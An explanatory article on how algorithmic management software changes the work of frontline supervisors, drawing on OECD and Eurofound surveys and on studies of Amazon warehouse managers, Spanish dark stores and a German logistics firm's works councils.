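# How management algorithms change the work of human supervisors

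## What supervisors do and which parts software has taken over

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly carry out tasks that human managers traditionally did, such as assigning work, monitoring it and evaluating the people who do it. Researchers first studied it on labour platforms, where an app assigns jobs to drivers and couriers, few of whom ever meet a manager. It has since spread to ordinary employment. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found it most often in finance, information and communications, and transport.

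In ordinary employment, a frontline supervisor usually stands between the software and the worker. Frontline supervisors direct workers in person or by phone. They include area managers in warehouses, team leaders in call centres, shift leads in shops and dispatchers in trucking firms. They are the lowest tier of middle management, which includes every manager between the workers and the top of the firm. How much software changes their job depends on which tasks it takes on and how much of each task it leaves to them.

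### Seven tasks and four degrees of automation

Supervisors decide who does what, where and when. They set the pace of work, or pass on a pace that someone above them has set. They judge how well people perform and discipline those who fall short. Many have a say in hiring. They also handle problems nobody planned for, such as a jammed printer, a sick child or an order that fits no category. They turn head office's targets into instructions for the team and tell head office what is going wrong on the floor.

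The last two tasks are easy to overlook because nobody schedules them, but they are probably where a supervisor's own knowledge matters most. For example, a supervisor may know that a slow packing station has a bad printer, which a productivity record containing only parcels per hour would not show.

*How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists 15 management tools that give a fair idea of what software now does. Four instruct workers: they allocate schedules, allocate activities, assign clients and give task instructions. Seven monitor: they track completion of work, working time, speed, the content or tone of conversations and emails, location, fatigue, and health and safety. Four evaluate: they set targets, reward good performance, sanction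 poor performance and keep a leaderboard. The list omits the handling of exceptions and also hiring, although software that ranks applicants is common.

Software may only inform the supervisor, recommend an action, act unless the supervisor stops it in time, or act alone. How much of a task it has taken over depends on which of these it does. Suppose a packer on a temporary contract is due at six in the morning and arrives at 6.25 because the bus broke down. The table follows this late arrival through all seven tasks.

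| Task | Software informs | Software recommends | Software decides unless stopped | Software decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | A screen shows an empty station; the supervisor finds cover | It proposes a colleague from loading; the supervisor picks that person or another | It moves the colleague at 6.10 unless the supervisor cancels | The colleague's handset displays the new task; the supervisor may learn of it later |
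| Setting the pace | It shows that the team is 40 parcels behind | It suggests a higher hourly target | It raises the target at 6.30 unless the supervisor holds it | It raises the target |
| Judging performance | It logs 25 minutes | It suggests a lower punctuality rating | It enters the lower rating on Friday unless the supervisor amends it | The rating drops |
| Disciplining | It shows a third late arrival this month | It drafts a warning for the supervisor to sign or discard | It sends the warning at two o'clock unless the supervisor withdraws it | It sends the warning |
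| Hiring | It shows the lateness record when the packer applies for a permanent post | It ranks the packer near the bottom | It rejects the packer after two days unless the supervisor steps in | It rejects the packer |
| Handling exceptions | It gives no reason; the supervisor asks and hears about the bus | It suggests the code "unexcused"; the supervisor can choose another | It records "unexcused" unless the supervisor changes the code that day | It records "unexcused", whatever happened to the bus |
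| Passing information | The supervisor reports to the site manager, using the log | It drafts the report | It sends the report at noon unless the supervisor edits it | Site manager and packer get messages directly |

The largest step in the table is from software that recommends to software that decides unless a supervisor stops it, because the effect of doing nothing reverses. If a busy supervisor ignores a draft warning, it stays off the packer's file, but if the warning takes effect at two o'clock unless cancelled, ignoring it puts it on the file. In both cases, the firm can truthfully say a human is in charge.

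The degree of automation can vary by task within a single workplace. A warehouse might let software assign all tasks on its own but still require a supervisor to sign warnings, so it makes little sense to ask whether the algorithm or the manager is in charge without naming the task.

### The right to override and the ability to do it

Discretion is a supervisor's recognised freedom to decide a matter by their own judgement. A supervisor who excuses a packer's late arrival is using discretion if the firm accepts that supervisors may do so. Quietly editing the time log without that acceptance is a workaround that lasts only until someone audits the log.

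An override is a human decision that replaces or alters what the system recommended or decided, such as withdrawing a warning or sending a different colleague to an empty station. A supervisor has nothing to override when the software only provides information, and can at most ask someone else to undo the result when the software decides alone.

Between those extremes, firms often give supervisors a formal right to override the software. That right is useful only to the extent that supervisors can use it in practice, which depends on several factors.

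To review automated warnings properly, supervisors need information, time and the freedom to override the system without being penalized. Before withdrawing a warning for lateness, for example, a supervisor has to know that the system counted three late arrivals and had no data about buses. A supervisor who gets 30 such warnings in an eight-hour shift and needs ten minutes to investigate each would need five hours to check them all, so most will go unchecked however conscientious the supervisor is. If the site manager also receives a weekly count of overrides, the supervisor has to defend each one. Wrongly cancelling a warning is then a visible, personal mistake, while a supervisor who lets a bad warning stand has followed procedure. Amazon's area managers, who enforce rates they did not set, face this kind of pressure. Courts have had to examine whether human review was real or only nominal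 in cases such as those over Uber's account deactivations.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. A supervisor with this bias could look into the packer's case but doesn't, because the screen seems authoritative. From outside, automation bias is hard to distinguish from shortage of time or fear of the site manager, since each can result in a long column of accepted recommendations. So can a system that is right every time. A firm's response should depend on the cause, because training might reduce automation bias but would not give a supervisor five more hours to check cases.

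Supervisors also face role conflict, meaning demands they cannot all meet. They have to enforce the target and keep the trust of a team that knows a packer was late because of the bus. Before the software, a supervisor could often resolve this by overlooking the late arrival. An automatic log makes that harder because others can read the record. It may also give the supervisor an excuse, who can tell the packer that the system sent the warning and nothing could be done, whether or not that is true.

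### The OECD survey of managers

The broadest evidence on how common these tools are comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD working paper of February 2025. It draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, each at a different firm, in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The managers reported whether their firms provided any of the 15 tools.

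| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any kind | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The figures for the four European countries are similar, ranging from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. The United States is unusual because its figure for any kind of tool is about the same as its figure for each kind, so nearly every American firm that had one kind must have had all three. American firms also tended to have more tools. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of US managers were at firms that provided ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had between three and five, and Japanese adopters mostly had one.

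Firms outside the United States used software less where the stakes for workers were higher. European firms adopted evaluation tools about half as often as tools for instruction or monitoring. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had a tool for sanctioning poor performance, against 23% with one for rewarding good performance. The countries differed most in monitoring workers' conversations and communications. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD, which represents unions in the organisation's work, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 55% of US firms did this, against 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. So when the OECD surveyed firms, human supervisors in Europe and Japan still did most of the disciplining and most of the judging of how workers talked to customers.

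Sixty per cent of managers who used the tools thought that the tools improved the quality of their decisions, which they attributed to having more information, speed and autonomy. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* reports that their job satisfaction often rose as well. Of these managers, 60% reported a greater need for analytical skills and only 3% a smaller one, while 32% reported a greater need for social skills such as listening and resolving conflicts. American managers commonly believed that the tools made decisions less biased, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase in bias.

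The finding that managers gained autonomy is hard to reconcile with the idea that software strips them of discretion, but it may be accurate for the managers who reported it. A mid-level manager with a dashboard no longer has to wait for a shift lead's account of the morning, and can move staff between departments without asking. This gives the manager more autonomy and possibly leaves the shift lead with less, because the manager used to depend on the shift lead for the facts. The OECD's published results do not separate tiers of management, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume the finding applies to supervisors such as shift leads.

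Nearly two-thirds of the users also reported at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong (28%), followed by an inability to follow the tool's logic (27%) and inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health (27%). The first two directly affect managers' ability to override the tool. Managers who cannot follow its logic lack the information to disagree with it, and disagreeing is risky when it is unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision. The United States, which had the most tools, also had the largest share of managers reporting problems.

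Nearly 90% of managers said that their firms had taken at least one precaution, such as guidelines, audits or a complaint channel, and almost two-thirds said that their firms consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC objects that firms mainly consulted managers. The OECD concedes that nobody yet knows how well these measures work.

### What a survey of managers cannot show

The 90% and 79% figures are high partly because the OECD's definition is broad. It includes tools that only collect data about workers without processing it, and tools without AI, so a firm with an electronic time clock can qualify. The EU's AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, a gap that Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, want new legislation to close. Other surveys produce very different figures. The European Parliament's research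 service (EPRS, 2025) cites an estimate of 14.5% of firms, from a 2024 survey of European enterprises, and a Eurobarometer average of 51.3%. It advises caution with all the estimates because the surveys differ in wording, in what they count and in whom they ask. A study for the European Commission put the figure at a quarter of workplaces (Euronews, 2025).

A firm also counts as an adopter whether its software monitors five people or five thousand. Surveys of employees give a better idea of how many people the software affects. In Eurofound's analysis of the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks and 10% that one determined their working hours. These figures cover the whole EU, while the OECD's cover four member states, and employees may not know about every program that tracks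 them. Those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 19% of employees and 67% of firms. US workers report much more algorithmic management. Tech Policy Press' *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* cites survey research by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University, in which more than two-thirds of US workers reported some digital monitoring and nearly 40% said that algorithms assigned their tasks or schedules.

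Workers are also less content than the managers. Eurofound reported more job strain, meaning demands that exceed a person's resources for meeting them, among employees under algorithmic management. Performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being, and in jobs that were already strained it was associated with even more exhaustion and work-family conflict. These are correlations, and firms may well choose to monitor the jobs that were already hardest. In Norway, a survey of workers by Hilde Nagell for FEPS, a European think tank, also linked algorithmic management to less autonomy, heavier workloads and lower trust, though much depended on workplace conditions. Mid-level managers are badly placed to see any of this, especially because, as Eurofound also found, managers are less often subject to such software themselves.

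The 60% who reported better decisions were also judging their own work. To know whether decisions improved, someone would have to compare them with later outcomes, such as whether the packer who got the warning left the firm. A count of tools also cannot show how often supervisors thought the software was wrong, or what they did next.

A more recent poll, the Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, covered only small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies in the EU. Of these, 42% used AI or algorithmic management, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36% of the users applied it to monitoring performance and productivity and 30% to logistics, planning and staff scheduling. Ninety per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and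 only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Forty-nine per cent did not trust such systems in staff matters.

Taken at face value, that puts most of these firms in the left-hand columns of the table. But the poll excluded large companies, which adopt these tools more often, and its answers are not only about managing staff, since the most common use was customer service. "People take the decisions" is also a loose description, because under that wording a supervisor who lets 30 default warnings go out in a shift has taken 30 decisions.

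## Amazon warehouses: area managers enforcing rates they did not set

An area manager at an Amazon warehouse supervises workers, whom Amazon calls associates, and is responsible for how fast they work. The targets for each worker come from above, as do forecasts of how much work will arrive and how many people a shift will need. Researchers have interviewed managers in Poland and workers in the United States about how managers use these numbers, and the two groups give rather different accounts.

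### From a scan to a warning

Workers start a shift by scanning the barcode on their badge to log in. Items, shelves, containers and workstations also have barcodes, so every later scan adds to a record of what the worker handled, where and when. Cheon and Erickson (2025) reconstructed this process from workers' accounts in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*. Over two years of ethnographic research, which began in 2020, they followed three online communities of Amazon workers and interviewed 16 workers, none of them managers, from 16 warehouses in 12 US states.

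The software uses the scans to calculate a worker's rate, the number of tasks completed per hour. Workers in the online communities said that newly hired pickers, who fetch items from shelves, were expected to pick more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season, or one every eight or nine seconds. The software also times the gaps between scans and records "time off task" after roughly three to five minutes without one.

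The area manager does not set the target rate. Amazon bases it on factors such as customer demand and location, according to Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*. BloombergQuint reports that algorithms set the targets and flag the workers who miss them. In Canada, the targets shift constantly with data from the scanners, according to PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*. Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak's *Automated Processing of Data on Work Performance and Employee Evaluation* (2023) examines how Amazon in Poland turns scan data on productivity and quality into a weekly review of each worker.

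Area managers can follow each worker's output on a laptop, in a program called the Associate Development and Performance Tracker. When the software shows a low rate or a long gap in activity, they ask the worker what happened, which one of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees called "bridging" the dead time. They can clear the time off task if they accept the explanation, or give a verbal warning and escalate it if they don't. The same interviewee said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal.

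If a conveyor stops for 20 minutes, the packer beside it ends up with a lower rate and 20 minutes off task. The figures are accurate in that the packer scanned nothing during that time, but only someone who knows about the stoppage can tell that the packer was not at fault.

Managers can also edit the record. Scanners miss what workers call indirect work, such as restocking stations, clearing away empty containers or training a colleague. Unless someone enters a code for it by hand, a worker who spends an hour on such work will appear to have done nothing. So although area managers have little say over the target, they have a good deal of say over which minutes count against a worker. At one warehouse, an interviewee said, a worker who reached 99.6% of the rate still counted as underperforming if the manager thought they had no excuse.

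The majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, reported in December 2024 that Amazon requires low-level managers to audit warehouse workers.

### Who issues the warning?

People have disputed whether managers or software issue warnings at Amazon since April 2019, when the news site The Verge obtained documents about dismissals there. The documents describe a system that tracks each worker's rate and "automatically generates" warnings, as quoted in Conservative Daily News (2019). Amazon dismissed more than 300 workers at one Baltimore facility in one year, according to *Amazon workers are supervised by AI*, a blog post by the vendor fba.help that credits the figure to Business Insider. The post adds that the system could issue warnings and end contracts without a supervisor's intervention.

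Amazon told The Verge that supervisors can always override the system. According to Digital Trends, a spokesperson also told MIT Technology Review that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees, because Amazon first gives them coaching and additional training.

The first reply is consistent with the documents if the software issued warnings by default and supervisors could cancel them. Without a count of how often supervisors did so, it is hard to tell from their right to override how many of the dismissals a person had considered.

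Area managers did not have the final say on discipline either. Michael Garrigan, an entry-level manager at Amazon's Phoenix warehouses from 2020 to early 2022, recalled that Amazon was so worried about losing workers that it rolled back the policies managers had to enforce. Managers joked that their write-ups made no difference because human resources would exempt the worker (Fortune, 2022).

A 2021 New York Times investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that Amazon's system for handling personal leave led to unintended dismissals at JFK8, its warehouse on Staten Island. The system jammed during the pandemic and sent workers a "blizzard" of notices accusing them of abandoning their jobs, and staff scrambled to keep them from being fired.

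### What managers in Poland told researchers

The fullest evidence from managers themselves comes from Poland. For *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, Miszczyński, Pieczka and Klimek (2026) interviewed 26 managers at Amazon warehouses, 14 in 2018–2019 and 12 in 2023–2025. The interviewees were at levels 4 to 6 of Amazon's hierarchy. Level 4 includes new area managers and entry-level safety and human resources staff. Experienced area managers are at level 5, and level 6 consists of operations managers, who oversee shifts and departments.

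Almost all of the managers privately doubted Amazon's forecasts, and some kept their own spreadsheets. One operations manager put the forecasts' error rate at 40 or 50%. This manager's team corrects for the errors by hand, taking more leave or working overtime, and does not tell higher managers. If the outcome then differs from the plan, the manager said, there is always a coherent story to explain it.

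Another operations manager had noticed that Germans order more when it rains for weeks in summer. Local managers knew to prepare overtime and call temp agencies. As far as this manager could tell, Amazon's data team in Seattle had never noticed this pattern.

Managers also soften how they present the numbers to workers. One described trying to avoid specific figures, although the manager's example included one, that a worker was 20% slower than others on the line. The manager also described asking the worker what was different about his work, whether something had broken down and, if so, why he hadn't reported it. Another said that managers can discount a bad report if the worker's computer had failed. In appraisals, some managers defend workers by citing Amazon's Leadership Principles, a code that employees learn by heart, because this is safer than contradicting the company.

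One manager said the extra work and explaining made this leniency impossible to sustain. Another lost the support of human resources after siding with employees against it, so nobody warned the manager when, as the manager put it, someone was setting a trap.

In public, managers show an enthusiasm that many do not feel. They hold five-minute meetings at the start of each shift and after lunch, where they praise "small wins" and push the next target. One admitted to wondering during the meetings who they were for. Another disliked handing out "Bezosy", tokens named after Amazon's founder that workers exchange for gadgets, but did so to avoid seeming disengaged.

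Managers mostly keep quiet with their own superiors. An entry-level manager asked two or three questions at the end of a meeting and got a reprimand the next day for showing the warehouse in a bad light. The manager added that on European calls, French and British colleagues say openly when something can't be done.

Role conflict explains much of this behaviour. The shift's collective rate is a key measure in a manager's assessment, so a manager who excuses a slow worker still has to account for a slow shift. Asking about a broken machine meets both demands because the manager raises the low rate and the worker gets a chance to explain it. Managers had no such compromise with headquarters, and they felt insecure in their own jobs. One warehouse area manager had joined a team of about ten and was the only one left, which is separate from Amazon's cuts to its corporate managers.

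Miszczyński and colleagues found their interviewees through informal networks and referrals, and they acknowledge that unhappy managers may be overrepresented. To counter this, they looked for people who did not fit the pattern and compared the interviews with dashboards and internal documents. The 40 or 50% error rate is one person's estimate, and because the researchers removed dates from the quotations to protect the speakers, it may describe software from 2018 or from 2025. Forecasting could have improved a lot between those years.

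Also, most of the managers they cite for working around forecasts are operations managers, who oversee whole shifts and departments. Area managers may have less room to do this. Not all managers resent the software, and BloombergQuint reports that managers say they can accomplish more with it.

Poland is also an unusual setting. Amazon uses its warehouses there to serve foreign markets, usually Germany, more cheaply, and unions are weak. The authors do not expect the same behaviour everywhere. For example, supervisors in Spanish dark stores (small warehouses that fill only online orders) work under different conditions.

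### Do quiet corrections hide the software's faults?

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* ends by arguing that these workarounds make the system look better than it is. When a manager quietly corrects a bad forecast, the shift runs smoothly, and headquarters takes the good result as evidence that the system is robust. Leniency towards workers could have a similar effect, because a harsh rule seems more tolerable when a considerate manager applies it, which gives workers less reason to fight it.

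The argument is only partly convincing for forecasts. Suppose the software predicts 100,000 parcels, and a manager who expects 140,000 calls in agency workers. If 140,000 arrive and the team ships them all, no customer complains. But Amazon scans its parcels, so it can still compare the actual number with the forecast. By preventing the damage, the manager makes fixing the software less urgent, but the error remains visible in the data.

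The argument is stronger when a correction removes the only evidence of a mistake. If a manager clears 20 minutes of time off task after a conveyor fails, the worker isn't penalized for it, but the record may no longer show that the software counted a mechanical fault against the worker. If hundreds of managers do the same, engineers who look only at the corrected records will think the software is more accurate than it is. Amazon could avoid this by keeping the original entry and the reason for clearing it.

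Miszczyński and colleagues interviewed managers in the warehouses but not the people at headquarters who read the results, so they are inferring what headquarters concludes. They also allow for a more hopeful outcome, in which enough managers use the same workaround that Amazon may change the metric or turn a recurring exception into a procedure.

### How workers see their managers

In Cheon and Erickson's interviews with American workers, managers amplified or reduced the software's effect depending on how harshly or leniently they treated gaps in the data. One worker's record wrongly showed an hour-long break. The manager accepted that it was a mistake, but the worker credited their good relationship and said such errors could cause trouble for others. Another said that managers sometimes believe an explanation and sometimes give a warning anyway. A third complained that some managers abuse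 the tracking to check whether a worker is moving fast enough.

Cheon and Erickson call the manager a "context prober", someone who checks whether a low number has an innocent explanation. Because a manager can clear a flag without knowing how the software produced it, this role is narrower than that of an algorithmic broker, who explains and adapts a system's output for those who must act on it.

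Managers also edited records for their own benefit. One worker said that managers "hide hours" to improve their throughput per hour, which is a team's total volume divided by its total hours. A team that processes 10,000 items in 100 hours has a throughput of 100 items per hour. If the manager hides ten of those hours, the figure rises to about 111 without anyone working faster.

Managers may seem kind in Poland and unpredictable in America partly because of whom the researchers asked. Managers describing their own conduct are more likely to mention a worker they protected than one they wrote up, while workers have more reason to remember a manager who didn't believe them. In both studies, though, what happens to a worker with a low number depends heavily on the individual manager.

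Craig Gent's research seems harder to reconcile with this. As Cheon and Erickson summarise it, Gent found that when a firm adopts algorithmic management, managers withdraw from the shop floor and lose decision-making authority to the algorithms. Gent studied a food distribution centre, which may explain the difference.

Both findings could also be true of a single warehouse, because a manager who rarely walks the floor can still decide from a laptop whether to clear a worker's time off task. Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive, told BloombergQuint that Amazon had noticed its managers sometimes becoming little more than "faces behind laptops" who hurried through the building on their way somewhere else. Such managers know less about what happened on the floor, so one who did not see the conveyor stop has to decide whether to believe the packer.

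Working with the numbers can distance supervisors from workers even when the supervisors are physically present. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who had helped run the picking process, said she had sent someone to pick for ten hours on busy days and forgotten even to say hello.

In Gent's account, managers lose authority to the software, whereas Cheon and Erickson's workers felt subordinate to both managers and software. Who holds authority probably depends on the task. At Amazon, software now largely sets the pace and assigns workers their next task. Managers still handle many of the exceptions, and their decisions can determine whether a worker gets a warning.

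### Staffing software and the plan to enforce it

More recently, Amazon began using software to help decide where to put people during a shift, a decision managers used to make from experience. In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents and Slack messages about several staffing systems. One calculates staffing plans, and another, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents included projected annual savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million. Amazon disputes those figures, saying they come from hypothetical models.

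Some managers ignored the recommendations, worked around them or asked engineers to turn the automation off. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites Business Insider's finding that one warehouse manager asked for an immediate shutdown soon after Amazon first tried enforcing the recommendations, and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement.

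Managers complained that the software cut staff after a brief dip in volume, pulled people away from urgent work and prevented managers from reassigning idle workers. One said automated staff moves left packages circulating around the building instead of going through on the first pass.

Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes another manager, who asked on Slack whether the software accounted for the fact that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and weighs less than 100 pounds. An operations manager in *The Algorithm's Middlemen* made a similar point about older workers who struggle to read the small type on a scanner. These managers have information about workers that the software may lack. But they are also allocating work by age and size,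 and a firm that wants to prevent discrimination has good reason to check that discretion.

Amazon had noticed many of the quiet corrections that might have made its software look reliable. According to IT之家, the company's documents listed overstaffing, exploited loopholes and hours that managers had hidden by editing time records. Amazon took these overrides as evidence that recommendations alone do not change what managers do, not that the software had limits. One document claimed that nobody could truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement.

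Amazon has a point that if the software recommends eight people for an area and the manager keeps twelve, nobody learns whether eight would have been enough. But nobody learns whether the manager was right to keep twelve either. This shows that such overrides make the software hard to evaluate, not that they make it look good. Amazon would learn more by enforcing the recommendations on some randomly chosen shifts and leaving the rest to managers than by enforcing them everywhere, which would leave no manager-run shifts for comparison.

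Amazon planned to go further than a trial of that kind, writing in one planning document that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", Shopifreaks reports. It would judge success that year partly by whether there were fewer manual interventions in staffing, and it planned to limit how far managers could depart from the recommendations. Another of its systems automatically records when workers in support roles check in. If it works, managers will probably have fewer chances to hide hours, because records of support work have depended most on codes entered by hand.

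Amazon called the premise of Business Insider's report wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, and that managers were still responsible for final staffing decisions. It also said the quotations came from an early planning document, the Slack channel contained only a handful of managers, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

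Amazon describes its other tools in similar terms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on the company's website, presents Project Eluna, an AI agent for warehouse operations, as a way to help operators make better-informed decisions.

Leaving the final decision to managers is difficult to reconcile with hard enforcement, although Amazon may have changed its plans since it wrote the document. If Amazon goes ahead, area managers will have less control over staffing and none over the target rate, but will still be responsible for the shift's output.

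## Dark stores in Spain and logistics firms in Germany: what decides how much discretion supervisors lose

Amazon's area managers have little say over targets. The cause could be the software itself, Amazon's choices about how to use it, or labour law that leaves Amazon free to make those choices, and evidence from one company cannot show which. Research on grocery delivery firms and a German logistics company helps to separate these explanations, although most comparisons are between firms that differ in more than one of these factors.

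### What the app controls in a dark store

Dark stores are small warehouses that fill only online orders and are closed to the public. Firms put them close to customers so that riders on bikes or mopeds can deliver groceries fast, often within 30 minutes. Each store has roughly 20 to 60 workers.

*Lost in Automation?* (2025), an article in Work and Occupations, uses 51 interviews with middle managers and shop-floor workers to examine how algorithmic management affects social relations in three Spanish dark stores. An earlier study of the same industry, *Back to the Dark Ages?* (2023), provides evidence on who decides what. In late 2022, Verdin, Rolf and colleagues interviewed 16 people from Getir, Gorillas, Glovo and Deliveroo Hop in Spain, Germany and the UK, including riders, pickers, shift leaders and store managers. The researchers found some of them through unions, so people with complaints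 may be overrepresented.

When an order comes in, an app on a handheld device shows a picker what to collect and where to find it. The app then directs a rider to the order and on to the customer. At busy times it bundles several orders into one trip. UK riders said they could not split or change the load, and one recalled an order for 36 litres of water.

The firms also time the work closely. One large Spanish operation cut the time pickers had for each order from 90 seconds to 60 and then to 45. In Germany, riders had a target speed of 15 km/h and had to explain themselves if they went slower than 6 km/h. One UK firm's system phoned riders who had been stationary for seven minutes, supposedly to check on their welfare. Some of these figures allow comparisons between workers. One UK picker said he had achieved the country's highest pick rate, for which the company gave him no reward or recognition.

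Head office controls much of the rest. Workers in the UK and Germany described a central system that chose the stock with little input from the store, and some stores kept receiving items that did not sell. A German store manager thought the system forecast staffing needs from the previous week's sales, hourly orders, the weather and the number of riders available, with some allowance for sickness. A shift could have seven riders one week and three the next.

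### What store managers and shift leaders still decide

Shift leaders in dark stores supervise their team, pick orders alongside it and take in deliveries. Store managers are responsible for schedules, discipline, safety and the store's targets, and report to a regional office.

On paper this leaves store managers a fair amount of freedom. The German store manager said that few tasks had a fixed time, but also that managers constantly had to cover for missing staff, picking orders or even delivering them by bike. Their contract was for nine to five, but the store was open from 6.30 am to 11.30 pm and they could be called at any time. Being free to decide when to do paperwork was of little use because they had no time for it. Like Amazon's Polish managers in *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, this manager had to deal with the consequences of staffing plans made elsewhere.

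Managers also still made disciplinary decisions. At Gorillas in Germany, three warnings for the same thing meant dismissal, and the store manager made the final decision. Superiors pressured store managers when a store missed its targets, and wanted them to dismiss workers on probation who missed a single shift. Workers also reported that people were dismissed because a manager disliked them. Store managers therefore seem to have had more freedom to be harsh than to be lenient. The pressure to be harsh came from other managers, which matters when judging how much to blame the software.

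A rider in Spain described getting warnings for late deliveries because the system had told customers that their orders had arrived when they hadn't. A manager could in principle check for this error before issuing a warning, but whether they did probably depended on the manager. A Spanish trade unionist complained that head office had no standard procedures and that managers in every city worked in their own way. One Spanish store had changed managers three or four times in a few months, which gave workers little chance to build the kind of relationship that had helped some Amazon workers get errors corrected.

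The software also changed what workers could ask of a supervisor. A German rider recalled that he used to be able to arrange informally to take fewer or lighter orders when his back hurt. A newer system assigned his next order before he had returned to the store, so to rest he had to sign off the app and tell his supervisor.

### Three rounds of negotiation at a German logistics firm

Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp. In 2022 it was introducing software from a supplier they call AnalyticsTech. The researchers conducted 16 interviews and spent two days observing the software's introduction at one site.

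Workers wear sensors, and engineers install others around the building. The software uses the readings to recognise movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and to calculate walking distances, waiting times and the share of movements that strain the body. It does not give instructions about what to do next. The researchers divide the software's introduction into three phases: setting goals, producing data and using data.

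LogisticsCorp's central production department set the goals but had to negotiate them with others. It began with no savings target and mainly wanted to know why some processes ran slower than others, a question managers had largely answered by gut feeling. It needed AnalyticsTech's technical knowledge, and took several years to train its own engineers to use the software independently. It also needed local managers to persuade workers and to test whether the results were plausible, so it had to show these managers that the software would help their sites.

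The department also needed the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them to their employer. A committee of the company's central works council checked the software against data protection law, and works councils at four sites consented to a trial. Management and the works councils then signed an agreement that lets workers refuse to take part and allows the company to use the data only anonymously. The company may not measure people during breaks or monitor individual performance. The agreement also forbids monitoring workers in real time, although AnalyticsTech's software can do so.

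Process engineers, data scientists, shift leaders and workers all helped produce the data. Engineers and local managers first decided what to investigate at each site. The engineers then toured the site, asked workers about faulty machines and delays, and agreed with local managers and shift leaders on which processes to measure. The measurement ran for two weeks.

Workers had the most leverage during this phase because they could ruin the data. Process engineers said that workers who distrusted the measurements had left off their wearables, removed sensors or deliberately worked more slowly. Workers called themselves "lab rats" and doubted that the company would keep its promises about monitoring. Few understood what the measurement was for, so those who accepted it did so mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders. Local managers therefore became algorithmic brokers,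 as Dutch police intelligence officers did with crime forecasts.

Once LogisticsCorp had the data, it no longer needed the workers' help. Process engineers led the analysis, and data scientists prepared as many as 500 charts for a single project. The engineers then negotiated with local managers over what the charts meant and what to change, such as the floor layout, racking or number of packaging machines. Workers took no part, and the researchers do not list the works council among the parties at this stage.

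Local managers gained a say in improvements, but headquarters could now see in detail how each site worked and compare the sites. It planned to use the best sites' figures to set targets for the rest. Site managers who once knew much more about their sites than anyone at headquarters lost part of that advantage, even though the software made no decisions.

### Why the researchers expect little automation

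Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that conventional firms can automate management decisions only within narrow limits. Much of the work on a platform such as Uber is recorded digitally as it happens, but LogisticsCorp had to build its records slowly and depended on workers' cooperation to do so. It also had to satisfy more parties than a platform does, including works councils and its own local managers.

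Then someone had to interpret the results. As one process engineer explained, the algorithm shows what happens in a process but not what is good or bad about it. Suppose a chart shows packers waiting for ten minutes every morning. The company should buy another machine if the existing one is overloaded, but not if the packers are waiting for a lorry that always arrives late.

The argument is convincing for LogisticsCorp but does not apply equally to all conventional employers. Although dark stores mostly employ their workers directly, each pick goes through an app, so the data exist from the start. Amazon's scanners produce similar records. The deciding factor is probably whether the work already leaves a digital record, and more ordinary employers are buying systems that create one.

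Human interpretation may also have become less necessary since 2022, because AI models are now far better at analysing this kind of data. They could go through 500 charts much faster than an engineer. They would still need data on the late lorry, but a delivery record might be enough.

### What works councils change for supervisors

Germany has no law aimed specifically at algorithmic management, according to INCODING, an EU-funded research project. LogisticsCorp's works councils drew their influence from a more general rule that requires employers to have the works council's approval before introducing technology that can monitor performance.

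Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 entitles works councils at all private companies to know the rules and parameters of algorithms that may affect working conditions (Godino, Junte and Molina, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management at work*). Glovo's works council requested this information in October 2022. The right could help a works council discover, for example, that lateness triggers an automatic warning, but the council would still have to bargain to get the rule changed.

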